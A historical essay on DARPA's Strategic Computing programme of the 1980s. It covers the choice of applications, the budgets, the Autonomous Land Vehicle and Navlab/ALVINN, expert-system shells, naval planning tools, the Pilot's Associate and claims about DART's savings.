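DARPA concluded from this that computers with inflexible logic were losing their value as battles became faster and less predictable. Its planners claimed that military needs for handling uncertainty were far more demanding than civilian ones. They have a point, because a machine that can do only what its specification covers is vulnerable to an enemy who looks for the cases its designers left out. This is an argument that military need favours general systems, and it conflicts with the habit of buying equipment to a precise written requirement.

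But the example supports a smaller conclusion than the one DARPA needed, because a radar that copes with a new manoeuvre still only tracks aircraft. DARPA had in mind expert systems, whose rules people can change quickly, so crews could have corrected the radar themselves. That would have been a general method inside a narrow system, and a person would still have had to notice the trick and think of the answer.

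The planners gave other examples in which a machine would have to operate without human help, such as defence against nuclear missiles, where people might have too little time to decide and events would be very hard to predict. They also admitted that commanders worried about how autonomous systems would behave as peace turned to war, when the rules for opening fire can change quickly.

Some computer scientists thought this was a reason not to build such machines. Severo Ornstein and Terry Winograd, of the newly formed Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility, argued that computers were too unreliable and unpredictable to control nuclear weapons. Making the machines adaptable would not resolve that objection and might strengthen it, because testers cannot check in advance what a machine will do in situations nobody has foreseen.

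### How DARPA chose the applications

The October plan listed eight considerations for choosing applications. Each application had to promise a major gain in defence capability in realistic combat at the time the services could field it. It had to require an "aggressive but feasible" level of performance from the AI, produce new know-how in areas such as planning and learning, and test the technology at realistic scale, because methods that worked in the laboratory might fail on larger problems. It also had to provide a stable, accessible and visible setting for experiments. DARPA preferred applications that could borrow equipment and experienced staff from an existing military programme, and ones likely to help the services adopt the technology. Together, the applications had to involve the Army, Navy and Air Force.

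Half of these considerations were about how the application would help the research. The planners also treated their choices as replaceable, writing that an underwater vehicle might turn out to be better than a land vehicle, and a system for land battles better than a naval one. This flexibility suggests that they did not choose the land vehicle to meet an urgent military need for a robot scout.

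None of the three was a small task:

- The land vehicle would take a destination, plan a route of up to 50 kilometres from digital maps, avoid obstacles, identify targets and report what it found. DARPA estimated that its navigation would need an expert system of 6,500 rules, running 7,000 rules a second. Existing systems averaged 2,000 rules and ran 50 to 100 a second.
- The pilot's associate would take over routine chores, watch for early signs of mechanical failure and talk with the pilot. Each pilot would train their own associate, and the associates would pass some of what they learned to one another.
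- The battle management system would help the commander of an aircraft carrier group. It would suggest what the enemy intended, propose responses, simulate their results and explain its reasoning, and then write the orders for the course the commander chose.

Each would be far more general than the radar, but the planners didn't expect every part to be general. They thought speech and vision software could serve many military and commercial systems from the beginning. Planning and reasoning, the part of the programme closest to thinking, were less advanced, so developers would have to build narrow versions for each application first and look for reusable ones later. The planners attributed this narrow start to the state of the science, and no military customer had asked for it.

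### Whether the services had asked

Cooper wanted outside support for the plan, and he used DARPA money to get it. In January 1983 his superior and friend Richard DeLauer, the under secretary of defence for research, asked the Defense Science Board, a panel of outside advisers, to study military uses of the new computers. Joshua Lederberg, a Nobel prize-winning geneticist and co-creator of DENDRAL, led the task force. Its executive secretary was a DARPA programme manager, so the task force was not fully independent.

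The Defense Science Board task force published *Military Applications of New-Generation Computing Technologies* in December 1984, about a year after Strategic Computing began. It recommended seven applications. Three matched DARPA's choices, and the others were war simulation, electronic warfare, missile defence and logistics. Like Cooper, the task force thought DARPA was "absolutely right" to use three specific problems to force the technology forward and measure its progress. It also took a position closer to Kahn's by urging industry and the services' laboratories to keep developing generic expert-system tools, which units in the field could use to build their own applications.

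Members disagreed about how soon any of this would work, and the task force published their conflicting views in signed appendices. The Defense Science Board illustrated the difficulty by comparing a laboratory demonstration, which might use 100 rules and take a day to respond, with a system that people's lives depended on, which might need 10,000 rules and have to answer within a second.

Two members had deeper doubts. Frederick Brooks, who had led software development for IBM's System/360 computers, wrote that the plan favoured "the glamorous and speculative at the expense of the do-able". Robert Everett, president of the research organisation MITRE, thought the military needed a better understanding of its problems more than it needed greater computing power. Roland and Shiman write that neither Kahn nor Cooper listened very carefully to what the services wanted. Kahn meant to push technology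 towards new uses, while Cooper invented uses that he expected to drive its development.

In 1983 the requests for applications came mainly from DARPA's director, who was guessing what admirals, generals and members of Congress would support. This complicates the idea that military demand shaped the programme. If the applications later narrowed the research, that would be stronger evidence of how committing to demonstrations affects an agency's research than of what the armed forces wanted.

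### Where the money was supposed to go

Most of the planned money was for shared technology. The table gives DARPA's figures for the first three fiscal years. Infrastructure meant research computers, networks and chip-making services for everyone in the programme.

| | 1984 | 1985 | 1986 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Military applications | $6m (12%) | $15m (16%) | $27m (18%) |
| Technology base | $26m (52%) | $50m (53%) | $83m (55%) |
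| Infrastructure | $16m (32%) | $27m (28%) | $36m (24%) |
| Programme support | $2m (4%) | $3m (3%) | $4m (3%) |
| Total | $50m | $95m | $150m |

Applications account for $48 million of the $295 million, or 16%. In May, Kahn had given them 19% of the first-phase budget. The two figures cover different periods, so the drop may mean nothing, but there is no sign that Conway's rewriting moved money towards the weapons. Cooper changed the argument for the programme much more than he changed its early budget.

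The weapons may have been just a way to sell Strategic Computing. One participant at a 1985 conference came close to saying so: "Strategic Computing is already a success. We've got the money." Roland and Shiman judge, however, that fear of Japan's Fifth Generation project, a government programme in advanced computing, did the most to persuade Congress, which approved the funds in December 1983.

However, the early figures understate the planned role of applications. DARPA expected spending on them to rise rapidly in the late 1980s and peak near the end of the programme, although it set no amounts beyond 1986. The applications were also supposed to determine what researchers funded to work on shared technology had to deliver. Some of that technology had a distinctly military purpose. The technology base included production lines for gallium arsenide chips, which DARPA wanted because they could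 survive heavy radiation in space.

Spending fell well short of the plan. According to Roland and Shiman, DARPA spent $68.2 million of the planned $95 million in 1985, largely because the gallium arsenide work and other projects moved to the Strategic Defense Initiative, President Reagan's missile-defence programme. In 1986, after Congress cut military research and passed a law to reduce the deficit, the allocation was $116 million instead of the planned $150 million. Congress reserved $12 million of the $116 million for a computing centre at Syracuse University. The allocation fell to $102.3 million in 1987 and peaked at $132 million in 1988.

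These totals don't separate applications from shared technology, but the cuts suggest that applications did better. During 1986 the budget for new computer designs, a central part of the technology base, fell from nearly $40 million to less than $25 million. Across DARPA as a whole, the research offices lost an average of 27%, while the offices closest to military missions fared far better. James Tegnalia, the acting director in late 1985, favoured applications over the technology base when he released the programme's money. Applications may well have ended up with a larger share than DARPA had planned.

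Judging by the plan, the people who controlled defence money wanted to see named weapons before they would pay, but they did not insist that most of the money go to those weapons, so a considerable share could go to general research. The schedule was a tighter constraint than the budget. DARPA had promised demonstrations by set dates, and it started the applications at the same time as the research meant to supply them. The plan did not explain how engineers could design a vehicle around vision software that did not yet exist, or what they should use if the software was late.

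The way Cooper organised the programme made this harder. In July 1984 he moved Strategic Computing out of IPTO and into his own office, and by November he had set up a separate office for engineering applications under Clinton Kelly, who managed the land vehicle. Most of the technology base stayed with Kahn. The teams building the applications had deadlines and began with whatever technology they could already get.

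## 1984 to 1989: How demonstrations narrowed the Autonomous Land Vehicle

Of the three applications, the Autonomous Land Vehicle (ALV) depended most on research that nobody had done yet. Its computers had to find a road, and eventually a way across open country, from camera pictures taken as it moved. Kelly asked experienced vision researchers what they could achieve and by when. He thought their answers too cautious and "sort of added twenty percent to them". The researchers objected, and Roland and Shiman report that the final schedule was a compromise that Kelly still considered too easy and the researchers considered too hard.

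In August 1984 DARPA gave the aerospace company Martin Marietta $10.6 million over 42 months to build the vehicle and test it near Denver. The University of Maryland supplied the first vision software. Ronald Ohlander of IPTO ran a separate programme, SCVision, which paid universities and companies for more general vision research. Martin Marietta was supposed to add their results to the vehicle as they became ready.

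Late in 1984, DARPA added a demonstration of the Autonomous Land Vehicle for May 1985, six months before the first one in the plan, perhaps to coincide with budget hearings in Congress. The first SCVision contracts came through only in January 1985, and some contractors waited until August or the following year. Martin Marietta therefore built the vehicle mostly from parts it could buy, before many of its intended suppliers had begun work.

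### From the camera to the steering

The ALV was an eight-wheeled diesel vehicle with a fibreglass body, about 4.3 metres long and 3 metres high, and a colour video camera at the front. Martin Marietta's engineers explain how it drove in Lowrie, Thomas and colleagues (1985), *The Autonomous Land Vehicle (ALV) Preliminary Road-Following Demonstration*. For the first demonstration, the vision software produced a new description of the road every 2.4 seconds:

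1. The camera took a picture, and an image-processing computer combined its red, green and blue parts so that the road stood out from the ground beside it.
2. The software blurred the picture to hide the texture of the surface, then used a brightness threshold to divide it into road and non-road.
3. It traced the border between the two and calculated where the edges lay on the ground ahead. This gave a "scene model", a short list of points along the middle of the road.
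4. The navigation software checked the new points against the previous path. If they fitted well enough, it drew a smooth path through them.
5. The control software compared the vehicle's position with the path 25 times a second and corrected the steering and speed.

Vision took 60 times as long as a single steering correction, so the vehicle was always following a path based on an old picture. A longer path gave the computer more time, but the vehicle also drifted further from the true centre of the road. The engineers estimated the error in metres as 0.3 + 0.02*D*, where *D* is the length of the path. Because the vehicle was 3 metres wide and the road about 6, they allowed an error of 0.5 metres, which limited each path to 10 metres.

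The vehicle had to process two pictures in the time it took to travel those 10 metres. At 5 km/h, this left 3.6 seconds for each picture, and at 20 km/h it would have left 0.9 seconds. Each rise in the speed target therefore reduced the amount of analysis possible for each picture, unless the team found faster computers or a way to see accurately further ahead.

### The demonstrations

In May 1985 the vehicle covered 1,016 metres in 1,060 seconds, an average of about 3.5 km/h. It drove 870 metres, or 86% of the distance, under visual control. The rules required only 75% and let the navigation software use a stored map of the track for the rest. The software used the map 18 times, but later demonstrations did not allow this.

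The table compares Lowrie and colleagues' 1985 plan with what the vehicle did. The 1986 results come from *Video Road-Following for the Autonomous Land Vehicle* (Turk, Morgenthaler and colleagues, 1987), a second Martin Marietta paper, and the 1987 results come from Roland and Shiman.

| | Plan in 1985 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| May 1985 | 1 km of road at 5 km/h | 1,016 m at an average of 3.5 km/h |
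| November 1985 | 5 km of road at 10 km/h, with sharp corners and no use of the stored map | Completed a course with a sharp curve and a T-junction, where it had to turn round |
| 1986 | 20 km of road at 20 km/h, with junctions and obstacles | June: 4.5 km at up to 10 km/h. October: avoided obstacles, and reached 20 km/h on a clear stretch |
| 1987 | 10 km across country at 5 km/h | November: top speed of 20 km/h and average of 14 km/h on a road, passing plastic bins at up to 8 km/h |

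The November 1987 run beat its required average by 4 km/h, but it was close to what the plan had promised for 1986. The cross-country drive took place in the summer of 1987 as an experiment outside the formal series. A team from Hughes, one of the companies working on route planning, had the vehicle choose its own route from a digital map and follow it around gullies, bushes and rock outcrops. Roland and Shiman describe this as the first such drive by any autonomous vehicle. It also resembled the scouting job that DARPA had described to Congress much more closely than the road runs did.

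### How the software narrowed

Following a road was much harder than Kelly or Martin Marietta had expected. The most dependable program for finding the road, "Red minus Blue", subtracted one colour from the other to find the edge, because the pavement at the test site was mostly blue and the dirt beside it mostly red. Dirt that trucks carried onto the pavement caused errors, as did a low sun, shadows and fresh patches of tarmac. The team wrote a second program for sunny days with strong shadows. By early 1987 the team had tested a third, also meant for shadows, but had not yet used it to drive the vehicle.

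The geometry had similar problems. A picture is flat, so the software must assume something about the shape of the ground to work out how far away a point is. The team went through four sets of assumptions:

- Maryland's "vanishing point" program assumed that the edges of the road were parallel and used the point where they would appear to meet. It worked in the laboratory. Outdoors, a pothole at the edge could lead it to calculate a road that folded back over the vehicle.
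- The "flat-earth" program assumed that the road ahead lay in the same plane as the ground under the wheels. It was fast, but hills misled it, and so did the rocking of the vehicle's body.
- The "hill-and-dale" program assumed that the road kept the same width, and raised or lowered the ground in its model to fit. It coped with slopes but misjudged banked curves and junctions.
- The "zero-bank" program handled the curves but was too slow for the vehicle's computers.

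An observer from the BDM Corporation, which hosted some of the project's planning meetings, feared that the demonstrations were encouraging Martin Marietta to cut corners, citing the flat-earth program. The deadline probably did make that shortcut more attractive. Turk and colleagues describe the flat-earth program as much faster than the one it replaced and good enough for the roads and speeds of 1985 and 1986. But the vanishing-point program was already failing on real roads. The team also went on to develop hill-and-dale, so this narrowing was at least partly temporary.

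Other choices are harder to attribute to the technology. One contractor's obstacle-avoidance program worked only on roads, so the company couldn't test it in a parking lot. In July 1985 Martin Marietta proposed running two vehicles, one for university experiments and one for demonstrations. The second "would sacrifice generality in algorithms as necessary to meet demonstration objectives". This is unusually direct evidence, since Martin Marietta announced the trade-off in advance and gave the reason. Lowrie and colleagues at the company warned the same year that the programme would become "shortsighted" unless research stayed focused on general, long-range problems.

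Martin Marietta was too busy to run a separate experimental vehicle, and outside researchers got little time on the one it had. Preparations for the June 1986 demonstration began the previous December, and the team ran more than 400 tests in the last two months. Martin Marietta's computers did not use Unix, the operating system that most academics used, and had no ARPANET connection until at least late 1987. To try a program, researchers had to convert it and get help in Denver from staff who were preparing for the next demonstration. The speed targets also discouraged work that was best done slowly, such as finding better ways to divide a picture into regions.

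### Navlab

Ohlander had worried about this from the start. In 1984 he chose Carnegie Mellon to test road-following software on its own small robots, and in May 1985 he backed its proposal for a larger vehicle, later called Navlab (Navigation Laboratory). Kelly resisted because the project might take money and attention from the ALV, but he eventually agreed. Carnegie Mellon offered to build two vehicles for less than $1.2 million. The 1986 budget cuts left it with one, a converted Chevrolet van.

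Navlab, a van that carried its computers and graduate students on board, could reach about 32 km/h but travelled at 10 centimetres a second in early tests. DARPA did not advertise the runs, so the group could try software that might fail. Navlab's programs exchanged information through a "whiteboard", a variation on the blackboard that Carnegie Mellon had developed for Hearsay-II. That flexible design had lost to Harpy in the speech tests of 1976, ten years before Navlab used a version of it.

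The Navlab group had no public deadlines, but it did not find an all-purpose program either and ended up tailoring its software to particular conditions. *Color Vision for Road Following*, from Carnegie Mellon, describes two systems. SCARF was fast and could handle sun and shadow as long as the overall light stayed constant. UNSCARF was slower but still worked when clouds kept covering and uncovering the sun. According to Roland and Shiman, the group still maintained in 1991 that no single vision system could handle every kind of road. It had also largely given up on combining other contractors' software, because programs designed in a laboratory usually worked badly outdoors.

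### ALVINN

Dean Pomerleau, a graduate student in the group, trained a neural network instead of writing rules for finding a road. The network learned from examples, as Rosenblatt's perceptron had. He called it ALVINN, for Autonomous Land Vehicle In a Neural Network.

The first version, which Pomerleau describes in *ALVINN* (1988), had 1,217 inputs. A grid of 30 by 32 units held the brightness of a small video picture, and another of 8 by 32 held distances from a laser range finder. The remaining input indicated whether the road had been lighter or darker than its surroundings in the previous picture. All the inputs connected to 29 "hidden" units, which connected to 46 outputs. Forty-five outputs represented steering directions from sharp left to sharp right, and Navlab followed the one with the strongest signal. The last output gave the road's relative brightness for the next picture's input.

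Pomerleau trained the network on 1,200 computer-generated pictures of roads, each paired with the correct steering direction. The training program compared the network's output with the correct direction and adjusted the network's connections to reduce the difference, a method called backpropagation. After 40 passes through the pictures, the network came within two steps of the correct direction about 90% of the time on new computer-generated roads.

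The network then drove Navlab along a 400-metre path through a wooded part of the campus, in sunshine, at half a metre a second. Carnegie Mellon's hand-written software drove the same course about as accurately at twice the speed, but on a faster computer. That software had taken many months to develop and tune, whereas training the network took half an hour once Pomerleau had a program to generate simulated roads.

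The network learned to recognise roads in ways that Pomerleau had not programmed. Its hidden units mostly responded to whole roads when all the training roads had the same width, but typical units responded to a single edge when the widths varied.

Pomerleau later trained the network on human driving instead of artificial roads. *Efficient Training of Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation* describes a smaller network, with only five hidden units, that learned from about five minutes of human driving. Because a good driver stays in the middle of the road, the recorded driving alone would not have included examples of how to recover from a mistake. Pomerleau's software therefore shifted each picture sideways to make 14 more, as if the van had drifted, and calculated the right steering for each. The network drove the Navlab van at its top speed, more than twice as fast as any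 other system had driven it.

ALVINN learned to drive on a dirt road, a bicycle path, a suburban street and a two-lane highway, but Pomerleau used its general learning method to train a separate, narrow network for each. The early version could also swing back and forth between the two roads at a fork.

Strategic Computing helped pay for ALVINN through a contract entitled "Road Following". The Office of Naval Research and the civilian National Science Foundation also contributed. According to Roland and Shiman, Strategic Computing's planners had discounted neural networks, the method ALVINN used. The most general method to come out of the driving work was therefore one the plan had not called for. This supports Kahn's argument for letting researchers pursue unexpected opportunities, although one success does not show how often this works.

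### What reached the main vehicle, and why DARPA cancelled it

Martin Marietta became more eager to work with the universities once it learned how hard the task was. In the summer of 1986, Carnegie Mellon supplied software for planning paths, detecting obstacles and calibrating sensors, then began installing a large library of image-processing functions. Martin Marietta also enrolled an employee in Carnegie Mellon's Navlab group to keep up with its work.

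When engineers overhauled the ALV in 1987, they installed Carnegie Mellon's parallel computer, Warp, and switched to software that could run under Unix. They also split the vehicle's single block of reasoning software into separate programs, using a blackboard architecture, so that they could replace one without rewriting the rest. By its last demonstration, the ALV was a much better test vehicle than it had been in 1985.

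A panel of DARPA officials and researchers visited Denver on 6 November 1987, the day after that demonstration. Takeo Kanade of Carnegie Mellon praised Martin Marietta's efforts but called the project "too much demo-driven" and complained that the company spent much of its time "shopping" for existing techniques. Kanade had a stake because he worked on Navlab, but Martin Marietta's own July 1985 proposal supports his criticism. On the panel's advice, DARPA dropped the milestones and asked the company to maintain the ALV as a test vehicle for everyone.

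Few researchers came to use the ALV, and many preferred to collect pictures from its cameras and work on them at home. The first phase had cost more than $13 million, and keeping the vehicle available would have cost another $3 million to $4 million a year. The Army, its expected user, had no requirement for a robotic combat vehicle and showed little interest. One officer complained that the ALV was huge, slow and painted white, which would make it an easy target. DARPA cancelled the project in April 1988, days after Kelly left the agency, and Martin Marietta stopped work that winter.

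### The Army, the deadlines and the state of computer vision

Military demand is the weakest explanation for the narrowing, because the military hardly asked for the vehicle. Kahn had wanted an underwater vehicle, but the Navy already had secret research on underwater navigation, so he accepted a land vehicle for the Army. If the Army had badly wanted a robot scout, it would presumably have pushed for driving across country, not for faster laps of a paved track. The demonstrations were mainly for Congress and the press, whom Kelly invited to watch. A civilian agency that depended on annual budgets could have put a contractor under the same pressure.

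The deadlines explain why Martin Marietta chose familiar technology, gave up generality and had little time to work with outsiders. Navlab makes this explanation more convincing, because the same agency funded its work on the same problem in the same years without a public schedule. The comparison is imperfect because Navlab belonged to a university with years of experience in robotics, while Martin Marietta was an aerospace company whose job was to deliver a working vehicle.

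Immature vision technology better explains why each program worked only in certain conditions, since Carnegie Mellon and Ernst Dickmanns in West Germany had the same difficulty. Dickmanns worked at the armed forces' university in Munich but outside DARPA's programme. Dickmanns (2002) recalls that his group started from control engineering and ordinary microprocessors, and that the German and American researchers learned of each other's work only in 1985. His vehicle reached about 100 km/h on the autobahn by tracking features such as painted lines. Pomerleau, who was working on a competing approach, thought that relying on such features made the system much less general.

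Historians disagree about whether the ALV helped vision research. Roland and Shiman conclude that it stifled new technology and used money that might have done more good in the technology base. An essay from the Good Science Project argues that the ALV was valuable mainly because it created demand for vision research. DARPA's annual budget for image understanding rose from $2–3 million to $8–9 million when Strategic Computing began, and Ohlander thought that testing ideas on a real vehicle exposed their weaknesses sooner. The essay also cites Navlab's later progress. In 1995 a successor steered itself for 98% of a drive from Washington to San Diego.

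Much of the essay's best evidence comes from Navlab, which also had a practical application. Its researchers had to make a van drive outdoors, which forced them to combine cameras, maps and steering as Cooper had hoped. But they did not have to make it drive at a set speed in front of reporters on a set day. The ALV's troubles are therefore a stronger argument against frequent public deadlines than against giving researchers a practical problem.

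## 1984 to 1993: The failed general expert system and the planning tools that worked

Strategic Computing also funded general software directly. While Martin Marietta prepared the land vehicle for its demonstrations, two small California companies wrote programs that engineers could turn into expert systems for almost any subject. The companies had no public deadlines and were not building for a single weapon, so their work was closer than the land vehicle to the research Kahn had wanted. Their programs still fell short, whereas the Navy put into service a planning tool that did one job for one headquarters.

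### Rules and shells

Expert systems usually stored what specialists knew, their "knowledge base", as "if... then" rules for the inference engine to apply. Suppose an aircraft's knowledge base contains these two rules:

- If the fuel pump is running and the fuel pressure is low, then the valve is stuck.
- If the valve is stuck and the second tank is full, then switch tanks.

The engine can work forward from the instrument readings to the advice, or backward from the question of whether to switch tanks, checking each condition that the answer depends on. A shell is a reusable program that supplies the engine, a format for the knowledge, and ways to enter data and display results. One example is EMYCIN, which was MYCIN without its medical rules.

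A shell doesn't remove the slowest part of building an expert system, which is getting knowledge from specialists. Roland and Shiman report that MYCIN's 475 rules took 20 person-years. Strategic Computing's planners wanted cooperating expert systems with 30,000 rules, firing 12,000 of them a second. At MYCIN's pace, 30,000 rules would have taken more than 1,200 person-years to write, so the new shells also had to make collecting knowledge much faster.

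Edward Feigenbaum of Stanford, who had helped create DENDRAL and MYCIN, believed that an expert system's success depended mainly on the amount and quality of its knowledge. He called this "the knowledge principle". If he was right, the part of an expert system that engineers could reuse was less valuable than its knowledge.

*Knowledge Representation and Reasoning* (Fikes and Garvey, 2020), a history of DARPA's work in this area, describes other limits of simple rules. A rule might record a cause, a definition or a chance association, and the program would treat them all alike. MYCIN expressed its confidence in a conclusion as a number from –1 to 1, but early methods of this kind sometimes gave anomalous results. PROSPECTOR, an expert system for geologists, improved on plain rules by also storing categories, so once a geologist had reported pyrites, it did not need to ask whether sulphides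 were present. A single shell for every subject would need many such additions, and they would have to work together.

### The contracts with Teknowledge and IntelliCorp

In February 1984, Ronald Ohlander, who managed DARPA's AI work, invited proposals for expert-system research. He received fifty and chose six. Five dealt with particular problems, such as reasoning under uncertainty or explaining a conclusion to the user. The sixth, from a start-up called Teknowledge, was for a general tool. Lynn Conway then insisted on a second attempt at the general tool, so Ohlander added IntelliCorp, which had begun by selling biologists access to gene-cloning software. Feigenbaum had helped start both companies.

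Teknowledge's first contract was worth $1.8 million over two years. Its program, ABE, would let expert systems and ordinary software exchange data even if they used different programming languages. Frederick Hayes-Roth, who led the work and had earlier helped build Hearsay-II, compared ABE to the neocortex, the outer layer of the brain, which organises what the rest does.

IntelliCorp received $1.3 million to extend a shell it already sold, the Knowledge Engineering Environment (KEE). The new version was supposed to help collect knowledge, compare several hypothetical situations, revise its conclusions when a fact changed, make plans and justify its answers. Researchers had worked on each of these abilities before, but nobody had combined them in one program.

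The two contracts for software that DARPA hoped would serve all three military applications came to $3.1 million, a small sum next to the $22 million for the Pilot's Associate contracts of 1986. DARPA renewed both contracts in 1986, and the manager in charge requested $5.4 million for Teknowledge's second phase. Saul Amarel, who then ran the computing office, thought a "generic expert system" was a contradiction in terms, since an expert knows a particular field.

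### Why the parts did not combine

ABE arrived late and could not do all that Teknowledge had promised. It did help engineers model the Pilot's Associate and build a prototype of CASES, which let the Pacific Fleet's commander simulate naval campaigns. But Hayes-Roth concluded that, for the time being, developers would have to supply the intelligence needed to integrate ABE's components.

IntelliCorp also had an organisational problem. Richard Fikes, who led the project and later co-wrote the history of DARPA's work, left in October 1987 for a university post with steadier funding. The remaining researchers each worked on their own part, and no one took charge of connecting the parts. Later versions of KEE gained several abilities from the project, including comparing hypothetical situations, but the all-purpose tool never appeared.

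Both companies went back to building custom systems, in good part because of their commercial customers. General Motors, a major investor in Teknowledge, wanted its expert systems in C, a widely used programming language, but ABE was written in LISP, the language most AI researchers preferred. DARPA's second contract did not allow Teknowledge to spend the money on converting ABE to C. In this case, the military contract kept the company working on software it could not sell, even though its commercial investor wanted something practical.

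Private customers wanted narrow systems too. XCON, one of the best-known commercial successes, worked out which parts Digital Equipment Corporation should put in each customer's computer. By the mid-1980s the company estimated that XCON saved it $40 million a year. But the US Department of Commerce's *Critical Technology Assessment of the U.S. Artificial Intelligence Industry* (1994) found that four leading suppliers of AI tools had lost $106 million on revenue of $473 million between 1988 and 1993. A company with such losses can't easily wait for a general product, whether its customers are military or private.

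More modest shells did sell, and the Commerce Department thought engineers could easily use the same ones for most military and civilian purposes. So the idea behind EMYCIN survived, despite the failure to make one shell so capable that building a large expert system would become routine.

### Schwartz's criticism

Jack Schwartz, a mathematician and computer scientist from New York University, replaced Amarel in the autumn of 1987. In an encyclopedia article published that year, he argued that AI had not found any general principles that would let a machine organise its own knowledge. Expert systems worked, he wrote, by "narrowing the traditional goals of AI research" and relying on clever programming for special cases. He thought researchers might have to build many separate systems, each imitating one kind of reasoning in a field specialised enough to handle efficiently.

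Schwartz thought AI was possible in principle, but that computers were too slow and existing methods broke down on larger problems. He believed more spending would not supply the missing ideas, and he compared DARPA's approach to rowing to the moon. He preferred to wait for a promising technical development and then fund it.

Schwartz summoned the contractors one at a time to a hotel dining hall and gave them at most 15 minutes to justify their funding. Fikes called it "Kafkaesque". Schwartz let the contracts for general expert-system shells continue but told both companies not to expect further support for the tools after fiscal 1990. Spending on expert systems fell from $5.2 million in 1988 to $3 million in 1990.

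These cuts are a fairly good test of whether DARPA abandoned general work because the military wanted something narrower. Schwartz's stated reasons were scientific, and he also cancelled the land vehicle and cut other applications. He started new programmes in neural networks and machine learning, which were at least as general as the shells. But he spared AirLand Battle Management, a planning system for the Army, partly because the Army was so enthusiastic about it, and the general shells had no committed military customer to protect them.

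They were not close to success, though losing their funding may have hurt them. Hayes-Roth's own expectations had been falling. In 1987 he described the goal as 10,000 rules or more, a third of the original target. His revised 1992 article gave no target for speed. In 1993 he wrote that the current technology "had no hope of producing a robust and general human-like intelligence".

### Naval battle management

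Work on the Navy's planning tools began with a specific user and a specific job. DARPA and the Navy set up a test room at Pearl Harbor, near the Pacific Fleet's operational headquarters. The room received the same data as the headquarters but could not interfere with real operations. Experienced officers tried each version and told the developers what was wrong with it.

The first expert system tested there, FRESH (Force Requirements Expert System), tracked which ships were ready for duty and helped staff assign them. Developers started on it in 1984 and installed a prototype in June 1986. By 1987 the Navy was using it routinely, and it could do work in 90 minutes that had taken the staff about 15 hours. Officers could ask it questions in written English through a program that recognised about 5,000 words, including naval terms and ship names.

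FRESH was narrow. Unlike the developers of ABE and KEE, its developers could find out exactly what the staff needed to know and leave out everything else. The plan had described a battle-management system that would infer the enemy's intentions and write orders, but FRESH handled a much more orderly part of a commander's work.

A second naval system went aboard the aircraft carrier *Carl Vinson* in early 1986 to assess threats and suggest responses. Carnegie Mellon developed it from earlier shipboard work by Allen Newell and his colleagues. Much of the knowledge it needed was secret, and the university's researchers neither had security clearances nor wanted them. They worked with invented data and sent each new version to a naval laboratory, which added the real information and removed the secrets before returning the system. The researchers therefore could not see how the Navy was using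 the program. Fleet exercises in May 1986 still persuaded the Navy that the system was useful, although it was too slow to keep up with events.

Such successes are hard to count. When a colleague asked Newell how much AI the earlier shipboard system contained, he answered "none". Roland and Shiman think many AI purists shared his attitude that anything in practical use was no longer AI.

### Pilot's Associate

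The Pilot's Associate had an interested military customer as well, but its task was much broader. Early studies divided that task among five expert systems, one each to plan the mission, monitor the aircraft, assess the situation, choose tactics and communicate with the pilot. The Air Force's laboratory at Dayton, Ohio, managed most of the work.

The laboratory began without a detailed requirement, which left the contractors free to discover what the system should do. One of its scientists recalled the statement of work as "an almost philosophical document". This is a clear case of a military customer deliberately asking for something general. DARPA awarded Lockheed $13.2 million and McDonnell Aircraft $8.8 million, and each company paid half the cost of its work, hoping to win the contract for the next fighter aircraft.

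In March 1988 Lockheed demonstrated its version in a simulated cockpit. According to the Good Science Project, the system dealt with a stuck fuel valve, drew up a new mission plan and advised the pilot on how to evade an attack. The computing for a 30-minute flight took 180 minutes. The planners had expected this and were counting on faster computers. The Air Force was pleased enough to ask for a version that could fly within three years.

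Speed was an easier problem than giving the pilot sound advice. Each expert system pursued its own aim, so the pilot could receive conflicting advice. Lockheed's team responded with a "plan and goal graph", a map of what the pilot might be trying to achieve, which the program used to choose advice that fitted the pilot's aims. But the software still could not reliably recognise certain manoeuvres or predict where the aircraft would end up after them. By about 1991 it was clear that the system would not be used in a cockpit.

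The Air Force managers, Sheila Banks and Carl Lizza, wrote that year that the programme had "often needed nonexistent technology". They listed reasoning under uncertainty, modelling the pilot, and checking that an expert system was safe to rely on. DARPA had paid for research on reasoning under uncertainty since 1984, but the results were not good enough. The sponsors gave the contractors latitude and asked for broad competence, which the technology could not provide, so the Associate's failure is hard to blame on a narrow request.

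### Did DART pay for thirty years of AI research?

People often cite DART, the Dynamic Analysis and Replanning Tool, as proof that military AI research was worth the money. Around the Gulf War of 1991, US logistics planners used it to check that plans for moving troops and equipment had the transport they needed and that the timing worked. People still wrote the plans, but Fikes and Garvey report that DART cut this required check from four days to a matter of hours.

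The earliest traceable version of the claim about money is in the Commerce Department's 1994 assessment, which stated that DART "reportedly more than offset" everything DARPA had spent on AI research in 30 years. The passage gives no figure for the savings and does not identify who reported them.

The claim changed as others repeated it. Tate's *Smart Planning* (1996) cited the Commerce Department but left out "reportedly" and said DART had repaid all US government investment in AI over 30 years, rather than just DARPA's. Roland and Shiman (2002) reported a smaller claim, that DART had justified the AI spending of Strategic Computing alone. AAAI, the field's professional society, had every reason to use such a figure in *A Report to ARPA on Twenty-First Century Intelligent Systems* (1994), which it wrote to help DARPA choose future research. The report's discussion of DART credits AI research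 with "major contributions" but does not mention repayment.

The rest of the Commerce Department's account is also too generous. It credited DART with solving the "logistical nightmare" of the move to Saudi Arabia, but work on the prototype started only in November 1990, about three months after the first troops had arrived. Route Fifty's *Problems in first Gulf War spurred new system* (2003) describes thousands of containers stuck at ports because their paperwork called the contents "general cargo", and much of the material never reached the units it was meant for. This backlog shows that nobody had solved the logistics of the war, but not that DART failed, because tracking containers was a different job from checking plans.

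DART probably saved a lot of staff time and may have saved a lot of money, but without a calculation, the claim that it repaid decades of research is only an anecdote. Crediting Strategic Computing with DART is also doubtful, because DART came from a separate planning initiative that DARPA ran with the Air Force's Rome Laboratory from 1989 to 1998, at a cost of about $66 million.

DART was a narrow tool, but the initiative behind it also advanced a more general method, hierarchical task network planning. A planner of this kind uses stored strategies to break a large task into smaller ones until a person or machine can do each step directly. Researchers had described the idea in 1973, and the initiative developed it for military problems. NASA, a civilian agency, later used such planners for spacecraft and rovers.

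### Japan's Fifth Generation project

Japan ran a civilian programme with similar ambitions in the same years. The Ministry of International Trade and Industry started the Fifth Generation project in 1982 to develop computers that would reason from stored knowledge and communicate with people in ordinary language. Its researchers used logic programming, in which a programmer states facts and rules and the computer derives the answers. They also designed parallel machines to run these programs quickly. Kahn noted in his first draft of Strategic Computing that the Japanese also saw the potential of generic AI applications.

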